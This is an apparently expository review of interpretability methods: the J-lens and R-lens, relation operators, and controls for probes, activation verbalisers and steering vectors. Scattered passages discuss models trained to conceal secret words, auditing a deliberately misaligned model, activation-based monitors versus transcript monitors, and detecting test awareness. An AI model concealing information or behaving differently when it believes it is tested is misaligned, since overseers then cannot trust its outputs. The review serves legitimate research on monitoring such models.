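*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) uses Stein's lemma to show that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ if activations are Gaussian. On this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future output.

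The Gaussian condition matters even for a function of one variable. If $f(h) = h^3$, the slope at any point is $3h^2$. If $h$ has a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the regression line are both 3. If instead $h$ is always close to either 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the regression line passes close to (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is about 1.

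Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, since they contain outlier dimensions and massive activations. This doesn't refute the theorem, and Yan and colleagues give a formula for the error that non-Gaussian activations cause. They estimated this error at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks towards the output. The dispute is about how close the average Jacobian is to the regression slope in the layers where people use the lens.

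Nanda's review gives another reason to expect a gap. A regression captures what the final layer tends to contain when the model represents basketball, including all the ideas that usually accompany it. A Jacobian measures what would change if that representation were very slightly stronger. The results for the tuned lens, which is also a trained linear map, fit this description, since it listed *red* at layers where the J-lens still listed *color* or *Mars*.

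The gap could remain even if activations were Gaussian. Yan and colleagues' proof treats the final activation as a function of $h$ alone, but it also depends on the activations of other tokens, which are correlated with $h$. A regression attributes some of their effects to $h$, while a Jacobian holds those other activations fixed.

The regression formula includes a constant that the J-lens lacks, $\mathbb{E}[y]$, which is the model's average final activation. The J-lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation, so its constant part is $J\mu$, which need not be similar to $\mathbb{E}[y]$. Replacing $J\mu$ with $\mathbb{E}[y]$ would probably improve next-token predictions, because a model's average output favours common words, but it would add no information about the prompt.

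Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Most of these pairs either join a token to a near neighbour or include one of a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. When they built the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the right intermediate concept appeared in its top ten at an average of 22.1 places across six tasks, up from 18.7 with all pairs. Keeping only 1% of pairs reduced the average to 16.5. The gain from the 20% version varied by task, and it did slightly worse than the lens built from all pairs on multi-step factual questions.

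### Noise that comes from the matrix

The J-lens is least reliable in early layers, where it often lists fragments and unrelated words. This could be because the activations there contain nothing that a lens could put into words, or because the matrix is inaccurate. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation because the errors they estimate are largest far from the output.

There is now fairly direct evidence for it. In *R-lens* (August 2026), Blank, Bhatia and Nanda computed the averaged operator slightly differently and applied it to the same activations. They treated some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the divisor in each normalisation step, so that errors would build up less from layer to layer.

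With the R-lens, most of the unrelated words disappeared from the early layers. On the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked *against* first at layer 4, while the J-lens never listed it at that token. On "Jordan", in a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens listed *basketball* at layer 4, while the J-lens didn't list it until layer 20. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did, so the clearer readings reflect directions that affect the model's answers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models. Gong and colleagues' phrase-reading method also improved with the R-lens, placing the target phrase in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts, compared with 36.6% with the J-lens.

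### Why the lens failed on GPT-2

The failed replication on GPT-2 illustrates most of these problems, though it was careful in some respects. With $J$ set to the identity matrix, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched a direct numerical check. But in early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the model's next token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within about the top 43. In GPT-2 medium, the post counts the J-lens as better at one of 23 layers, but the two lenses' ranks at that layer differed by only one place.

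Word frequency inflated both lenses' scores through the bias $b_w$. Without that bias, the J-lens's median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still did worse than the other lens at all 11 layers without the bias, so word frequency doesn't explain the difference.

The apparent success of the trimmed matrix has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a matrix keeps only one direction, $J = \sigma u v^\top$. Leaving out the normalisation and bias, the scores become

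$$W_U J h = \sigma\,(v^\top h)\; W_U u$$

The list $W_U u$ is the same for every prompt. The prompt only affects the number $v^\top h$ that multiplies the list, and a negative number reverses the order, so only two rankings are possible. The trimmed GPT-2 matrix wasn't quite this extreme, but its surviving entries came from two coordinates already known for their unusually large values, which is why so few different tokens ever ranked first.

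The early positions in each text also seem to have distorted the average. Skipping the first 16 positions during fitting improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. Massive activations on the first tokens are a likely cause. Nanda and his collaborators skipped the first four tokens in their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B because those tokens' activations are unusually large.

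The experiment's main limits are its reliance on next-token prediction and its small models, which had only 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The small number of fitting sequences probably wasn't the problem, since Nanda's replication used only 25 prompts and still reproduced the results on typos and on prompts in other languages. It didn't reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, which he thinks may be due to experimental mistakes or a weaker model.

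### Structure that comes from the choice of norm

A researcher has to choose a norm, a measure of a vector's size, to say which directions an averaged operator amplifies most. Ostrow and colleagues use the ordinary length of the change in the final activation and note that other norms would be reasonable. The choice matters because the normalisation step rescales each coordinate before the model computes its scores.

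In Gemma 4 31B, this step shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Suppose a push changes two coordinates of the final activation by 3 and 0.3, and the model then divides the first by 30 and leaves the second unchanged. The first change was ten times as large as the second before this step, but is only a third as large (0.1 against 0.3) when it affects the scores.

An unfinished exploratory analysis of this model shows how the wrong norm can mislead. It compared layers by the output directions their averaged Jacobians write to. Measured by ordinary length, a few directions accounted for nearly all of the effect, which made the layers look similar. But pushing the model along those directions changed very little, and the pattern disappeared when the analysis included the rescaling or left out eight coordinates.

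A subtler version of the problem remained in the early layers. Each of their strongest directions added slightly to the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which rarely occur in real text. Summed over the whole vocabulary, these small changes look large, so the early layers still seemed to share a structure. The analysis therefore switched to a norm that weights each token by the probability the model gives it. Anthropic's models also show a block of similar early layers, and the same artefact might explain it, but checking this requires access to those models.

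### One relation's operator on another's subjects

Researchers have also used averaged operators to study how models recall facts. For a relation such as "is a city in the country", Hernandez and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a single linear map could take the model from its representation of the city to its representation of the country:

$$f_R(s) = W_R\, s + b_R$$

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* that this method linearises the model around a few example subjects and averages the results into a single map. Even if the map gives the right countries for new cities, it may not capture the city-to-country relation specifically.

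*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. With $k$ relations, this gives a $k \times k$ table, where each cell is the share of subjects for which the map produces the correct first token of the answer. If every map were specific to its own relation, only the diagonal would have high scores.

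Most maps scored highest on their own relation, but among 47 mostly unrelated relations, several maps scored above 0.7 on a relation they weren't built for. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 deliberately overlapping relations. The maps for the gender typically associated with a personal characteristic, a university degree and an occupation were interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map even scored higher than the characteristic map on the characteristic relation. Relations whose answers are countries formed another such group, while scores between groups with nothing in common were zero. The same grouping appeared in all three models tested, GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

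They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country connected with this". So a correct answer from the city map is evidence that the activation contains a country, but not that the model has worked out which country the city is in. Some of the overlap has even less to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the basic adjective.

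These maps were trained, not averaged from Jacobians, so the result may not fully apply to averaged operators. The averaged maps that Christ and colleagues built as a baseline, from eight examples per relation, had a mean score of only 0.41. Finer distinctions also seem to be possible in some subjects. Christ and colleagues used a compact network to generate maps for arithmetic relations absent from its training data, such as adding a particular number, and these maps scored 0.96 on average. For ordinary facts, this worked only when the new relation was nearly a duplicate of one in the training data.

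A map can also score well without using the subject at all. On the set of 79 relations, the network's maps averaged 0.42 on subjects it had not seen, but always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.30. The gender results are particularly open to this objection, since those questions have few possible answers. Valer and colleagues propose a measure of how far a model gives the same answer whatever the context:

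$$\text{CSS} = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability distribution over the possible answers for one context, a bar means an average over contexts, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the model gives the same probabilities for every context, in which case a map with $W_R = 0$ and the right constant would fit perfectly. It is 0 if the model is certain in every context and its answers are spread evenly over the options.

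## Whether a decoder reads the model or the text

A relation map that scores well by always giving the most common answer has learned about the task but not the activation. Any trained decoder can do the same. A probe may learn the task from its thousands of labelled training examples. A verbaliser, a language model trained or prompted to describe activations in words, already has general knowledge that it can answer from. Activations also often preserve the input well enough for either decoder to recover the text and work out the answer from it.

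### Random labels for words

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the examples, retrain the probe and test it on new examples. Shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, so the probe should do no better than chance. A higher score points to a mistake, such as an overlap between the training and test data. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a permutation test, with a p-value for the probe's score on the real labels. If that score is significantly higher than the shuffled scores, the activations and labels are related. But words are related to most of the labels researchers care about, so a probe that recognised only the words would usually pass this test too.

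Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder comparison. In a control task, each word type (each distinct word) gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw from 45 tags at the frequencies found in real text, so "love" might count as an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies:

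$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Suppose the test text is "Dogs love cats. Love hurts dogs." There are only two tags, and coin flips decide the control labels:

| | dogs | love | cats | love | hurts | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | noun | verb | noun | noun | verb | noun |
| Control label | verb | noun | verb | noun | verb | verb |

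One probe can recognise only the word, and in its training text "love" was usually a verb. It gets five of the six real tags and all six control labels right, so its selectivity is 83 − 100 = −17 points. Another probe can detect only whether a token is used as a noun or a verb, and it gets all six real tags right. On the control task, its best strategy is to answer "verb" for every noun, which is right for three of the four, and to give the same answer for both verbs, which is right for one of them. It gets four of the six control labels right, so its selectivity is 100 − 67 = 33 points.

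A permutation test can't distinguish between these two probes. Shuffling the labels leaves no pattern to learn, since "love" may be labelled a noun in one place and a verb in another, so both probes fall to chance and pass the test. The control task keeps a pattern that a probe can learn from words alone, so it measures how much of the probe's accuracy could have come from memorising words.

Hewitt and Liang ran control tasks on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. These are the results for its first layer:

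| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, and it could memorise an arbitrary tag for most of the vocabulary. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it scored slightly higher with arbitrary rules (93.0) than with real grammar (92.3). Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, but dropout, the usual method, didn't do so reliably.

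The probes also made different mistakes. The large probe often tagged names such as "Systems" as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, the error reveals more about the probe than about ELMo.

Probes can exploit shortcuts other than word identity, and a control's random labels have to match the shortcut being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls gives every state at a position the same random label, like a control task with positions in place of words. The other shuffles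 the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat this restricted shuffle, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

### What selectivity penalises

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks penalise a probe for its capacity. The ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so any probe large enough to memorise a vocabulary will have low selectivity, whether or not the activations represent parts of speech. Control tasks also give each word a single label, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. The paper instead keeps the labels unchanged and removes information from the activations, for instance by replacing them with one fixed vector per word, then measures how much information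 about the labels is lost.

The objection has a mathematical side. A model computes its activation $h$ from the text $x$ with fixed weights, so for any label $y$,

$$I(y;h) \le I(y;x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. An activation can't contain more information about a text's grammar than the text does. If information were the only thing that mattered, there would be no reason to probe activations for grammar at all. What a model can change is how easy the information is to extract.

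That is also the best defense of selectivity. Hewitt and Liang offer selectivity as context for a probe's accuracy, and it depends on more than the probe's size. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, although it was 0.6 points less accurate on the second. They think word identities are easier to recover from the first layer, so the probe could rely on them more there.

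Other measures directly quantify how hard the information is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe itself. A long list of arbitrary labels takes many bits to communicate, even if a large probe eventually learns it perfectly. Unlike selectivity, this method doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

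Selectivity can be misleading in practice. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Part of the problem is that control-task scores depend on the activation as well as the probe. To memorise a word's label, the probe has to recognise the word from the activation, so an activation that preserves words well lowers selectivity.

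*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends measuring selectivity and treats a high value as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That inference seems too strong if the property is supposed to be something the model learned, because a network with untrained layers can also have fairly high selectivity.

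### Probes on untrained encoders

Hewitt and Liang tested such a network. It kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but passed them through layers with random weights. These are the results for linear probes on parts of speech and their closest equivalent on dependencies:

| Encoder | Part of speech | Selectivity | Dependencies | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
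| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

The comparison isolates what training added to the layers above the embeddings, which was less than one point of accuracy for parts of speech and 5 to 10 points for dependencies. The difference makes sense because a word alone is often enough to guess its part of speech, while a dependency involves other words in the sentence.

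Training may have taught the layers something even when a probe does almost as well on untrained layers. A probe can identify words more easily from the untrained layers, and it may do just as well on the trained ones in a different way. Hewitt and Liang make this argument for ELMo's second layer, where probes have almost the same accuracy as on the untrained layers but much higher selectivity. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained encoders nearly matched trained ones at first but fell clearly behind when the probes had less training data, and so less chance to memorise words.

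Méloux and colleagues used the same kind of control, with random copies of BERT and Pythia. The comparison depends on which parts of the model a researcher randomises. If the control keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison can't show what those embeddings learned. If the embeddings are also random, the trained model's advantage over the control includes knowledge about single words, which has little to do with processing the sentence.

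### When the verbaliser needs only the text

Verbalisers are harder to control in this way because they answer open questions and bring their own knowledge of the world. The main worry is that a verbaliser may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from the reconstruction, as any reader of the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion. It is quite likely for activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, because part of the training in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* is to predict the text just before or after the activation's position.

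In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods for privileged information, which they define as information accessible from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. They applied Patchscope to a single activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a verbaliser to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens at one layer. The test questions, about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, came from benchmarks that earlier papers had used to validate these methods.

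The first baseline removes the activations. Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser's base model the original text and the question, with no extra training. They then built a second baseline to see whether the activations preserve enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct an input from its activations at layer 15, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

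| What the answering model receives | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations at a layer (LIT) | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| One activation (Patchscope) | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Original text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Text reconstructed from all activations | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

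LIT, the original text and the reconstruction all averaged 0.64. LIT did significantly better than the text on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Patchscope did far worse overall, even though it got one attempt per layer of the verbaliser and any correct attempt counted. With Ministral 8B, the text alone averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscope 0.27.

Reconstruction from a single activation was less accurate. Answers based on it matched Patchscope on about half of the tasks, but when the task was to identify an athlete's sport, they scored at most 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Patchscope.

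These results show that inverting the text would be enough to get LIT's scores, though they don't prove that LIT works this way. The benchmark therefore can't support a claim about anything beyond the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the same procedure as its method. One model turns the activation back into text, and a separate frozen model answers from that text alone, which at least makes it clear where the answers come from.

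### When the answer is not in the text

For a fairer test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained a target model on their biographies. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. A question about one of these people contains the name but not the answer, so a verbaliser that hasn't seen the biographies should need the target's activations. In one version, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with a name. Another version shuffles the facts between people, and the last uses invented names and invented attributes. These are averages over the six attributes for Llama:

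| Facts that the target learned | Text only | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Entirely invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalisers did reasonably well when a good guess from the name was enough, and LIT probably beat the text-only model partly because it had learned in training to answer briefly. When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscope's remaining successes were mostly on sports and games, where there are few possible answers and many attempts are likely to include the right one.

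Li and colleagues then trained the verbaliser on the invented facts as well, using a larger set of people and at most ten possible values per attribute. LIT's average rose to 0.24 and Patchscope's to 0.35. When the target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these facts, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. The scores were no lower with the untrained target, so they are poor evidence that the verbalisers read the facts from the target. With so few possible values, some correct answers in both conditions must also be lucky guesses.

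The zeros for invented facts are harder to interpret. The target could state the facts when asked, but they may not have been present in the activations the verbalisers received, which came from the first 15 layers. On the larger set, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 for new people, so the facts may have been hard for any method to extract. Verbalisers can also miss content that is there. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that couldn't name a concept that a linear classifier could still detect inside them.

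### How newer verbalisers compare

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a direct test for text inversion. Qwen 3 32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the researchers picked 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a". They gave an oracle the activations for the same phrase from both kinds of problem, so the tokens alone couldn't show which kind it was. The oracle classified both the same way in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

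The same researchers asked the oracle why Qwen was about to change course in an arithmetic problem. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They also ran the oracle without activations on topics that Chinese models tend to censor. On questions about Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, so its own knowledge was enough to produce what looked like the target's hidden belief. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this no-activation test as a standard check.

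Bauer and colleagues think some of the negative results come from how researchers tested the oracles. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it tended to answer "no" to everything, but the probabilities behind its answers gave an AUC of 0.83. An oracle also explained changes of course better when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only one, scoring 2.10 out of 5 instead of 1.26. The higher score modestly beat the text-only baseline, Qwen3-8B with the full text. However, oracles trained on narrow tasks never consistently beat a linear probe.

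A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models trained together to reconstruct activations accurately. The first describes an activation in a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the descriptions became more informative over training. They concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests, and use these tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

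Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence too, because a decoder can achieve much of it by quoting the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. This reconstructor explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% for a natural language autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions.

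Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether Qwen3-8B could guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer better from the NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. It did with almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, which suggests that Qwen's activations contain information about these traits that it doesn't report when asked. The comparison isn't quite even, because the verbaliser had a lot of training in describing text and the Qwen that read the documents had none. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from either source, so the descriptions revealed something about Qwen but little about the writers that a stronger model would have missed.

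The advantage disappears on ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether explanations help to predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's response. None of three activation-based tools, including NLAs, improved on a predictor given only the transcript. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

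The best evidence that verbalisers read the model comes from a test that keeps the text fixed and changes the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three versions of each of four base models, each version trained with other researchers' methods to conceal a different secret word (*moon*, *ship* or *snow*). They gave the three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied a verbaliser trained only on the base model. It named the right word at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain that difference. The signal may still be generic across prompts, since narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its subject even in activations on random text.

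Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar success that is harder to attribute. Auditing agents using an NLA could discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing its training data. But the verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so its weights contained some of the same knowledge, and the explanation might have come from those weights instead of the activations.

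### What a decoder has to beat

If the weights are fixed, an ideal reader of the prompt can answer a question about the prompt at least as well as any decoder of the activations. Denamganaï (2026) concludes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

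A verbaliser should therefore outperform two baselines before its output counts as information about the model. One is a reader of the full prompt that is at least as capable and has had comparable training on such questions, and the other is the same verbaliser without the activation. For a probe, the corresponding baselines are a probe given only the words and a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. A control task shows how much the probe could have memorised. A decoder that doesn't outperform the text-only baseline may still be right, since a model may well represent the sentiment of a review that anyone can read, but its output isn't evidence that the model does. If the decoder's answer changes correctly when the model changes and the text doesn't, as in the secret-word test, the text alone can't explain the result.

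A description can beat these baselines and still contain false details. Denamganaï used an NLA's reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent version containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

It is also hard to tell whether a decoder has detected a model's belief or only a feature of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs mentioned being tested less often when test prompts were made more realistic, and more often when the model was steered towards awareness of a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an activation that only encoded how artificial the prompt looked would respond to these changes in the same way.

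## Whether a steering effect comes from the direction or from any push

Steering changes the activation and leaves the text alone, so any change in behaviour must come from the intervention. A decoder's answer, by contrast, may come from the text instead of the activation. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does. Anyone who claims that a steering vector represents honesty has to show that other pushes don't have the same effect, and even then the vector may represent something else.

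### How researchers build a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of opposite answers to the same question, such as a flattering one and a frank one. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the two answers in pair $i$, the steering vector $v$ is the average difference, and steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream $x$:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

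Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but $v$ keeps every consistent difference, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector for explaining things by analogy, using prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a literal explanation. About 10% of the vector's length came from the word "Imagine". Xu blames this component for the collapse of the output under strong steering, and removed it before the main tests.

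Behaviour also doesn't pick out a unique direction. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. Steering with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 0, 5) then gives the same behaviour, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that infinitely many steering vectors can have the same effect. The argument applies only to small pushes, whose effect is given by $J$, the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations. $J$ changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect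 on one prompt may change the output on another.

Their experiments are less convincing. In the main one, they added a random unit vector to $v$ and found almost no change in behaviour. But the sum still contained $v$, and if $v$ had a length of 10, the cosine similarity between the two would be 0.995. They also compared $v$ with a vector from a different extraction method. The two vectors had similar effects even when they pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54 in one case), but that would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

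### Why a random direction is easy to beat

The standard control replaces $v$ with a random vector of the same norm. In Xu's experiment, such vectors left the score for explanations at about 3.22 out of 5, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger gap for 72 altered prompts on which a model failed. Pushing the activation towards its value on the unaltered prompt fixed 51.4% of the failures, compared with 2.78% for random pushes of equal length. But each prompt had its own correction, so the result doesn't establish a shared direction with a general meaning.

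Random vectors can also change a model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than an "anger" vector of the same length did. In one test from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, steering with the real vectors raised a model's expected rating from 3.48 to 3.82, while ten sets of random vectors lowered it to between 1.90 and 2.80. Because the random vectors caused the larger change, the researchers had to predict which way the rating should move, not just measure how far it moved. The control also showed that steering failed on a task with a different answer format, where the real vectors behaved like the random ones.

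More often, the trouble is that random vectors do too little. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that the model uses, and $r$ a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squared components of $r$ along $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r^\top u)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{typical } |\cos(r,u)| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

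For $d = 4{,}096$, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A push of length 64 along $u$ moves the activation 64 units in that direction, while a random push of the same length typically moves it only about 1 unit along $u$. Even if the model used 100 perpendicular directions for everything it did at that layer, only about 2.4% of a random vector's squared length would lie along them.

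A steering vector can therefore have a larger effect than random vectors only because the model is more sensitive to its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*) found that sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. They also confirmed that models barely respond to small pushes, so a random vector that moves the activation 1/64 as far along $u$ may have much less than 1/64 of the effect.

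### Matching the direction and matching the size

Researchers can improve either the direction or the length of a control vector. Isotropic random vectors are equally likely to point anywhere, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A covariance-matched vector is more likely to point in the directions where activations vary more. Researchers can get one by subtracting the activation of one random text from that of another.

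Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that covariance-matched vectors changed the model's output more than isotropic ones of equal length. An earlier post had called SAE errors pathological because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than an isotropic push of the same size. These errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with covariance-matched vectors, although the comparison varied by layer.

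Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter version. They averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which is how one builds a steering vector except that the pairs have no concept in common. They then compared pushes along two directions with pushes along a mixture of the two. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the pushes needed along each direction alone to get a certain response, the mixtures $(a, b)$ that produce the same response roughly satisfy

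$$\left(\frac{a}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{a_2}\right)^p = 1$$

An exponent of $p = 2$ means that the model treats a mixture just like a pure direction. The average was 2.42 for vectors that contrast real concepts, 2.05 for randomly paired ones and 2.03 for isotropic ones. At 2.42, an even mixture has to be about 6% longer than at 2 to have the same effect. This difference is small, but exponents for concept vectors stayed above 2 in all six models tested, so these directions have some special property beyond their covariance. The researchers add that neither a high exponent nor interpretable steering seems sufficient to identify a feature.

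The length of the control matters as well. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that norm matching "systematically understates the control", because a random vector of equal length does less damage. The objection also applies to self-report experiments such as those in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), where norm-matched random vectors didn't lead models to report an injection. Ferrara's alternative is effect matching, which adjusts the strength $\beta$ of the random vector $r$ until it disturbs the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does:

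$$D(\beta r) \approx D(\alpha v)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the push changes the model's predictions, as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without it. Matching a random vector's $D$ to a target can be difficult. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ferrara got 0.231 for the random vector against a target of 0.234, but in Mistral-7B the random vector overshot by about 40% (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, Ferrara used only vectors of fixed length.

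Effect matching can also hide a real effect. If researchers match a steering vector and its control on the behaviour they want to study, the two can't differ on it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead matched them by how much they changed the model's output outside the target behaviour. Across four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, the steering vectors clearly outperformed these effect-matched controls, as well as norm-matched vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels. General disruption is therefore a poor explanation for these effects.

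| Control vector | What it holds equal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, norm-matched | Length | Mostly misses the directions the model uses |
| Covariance-matched, norm-matched | Length and the usual variation of activations | May still disturb the model less |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | Length and source examples | May still disturb the model less |
| Effect-matched | Amount of disturbance | May need an unnaturally long push |
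| Steering vector for another concept | Length and method of construction | Depends on which concept one picks |

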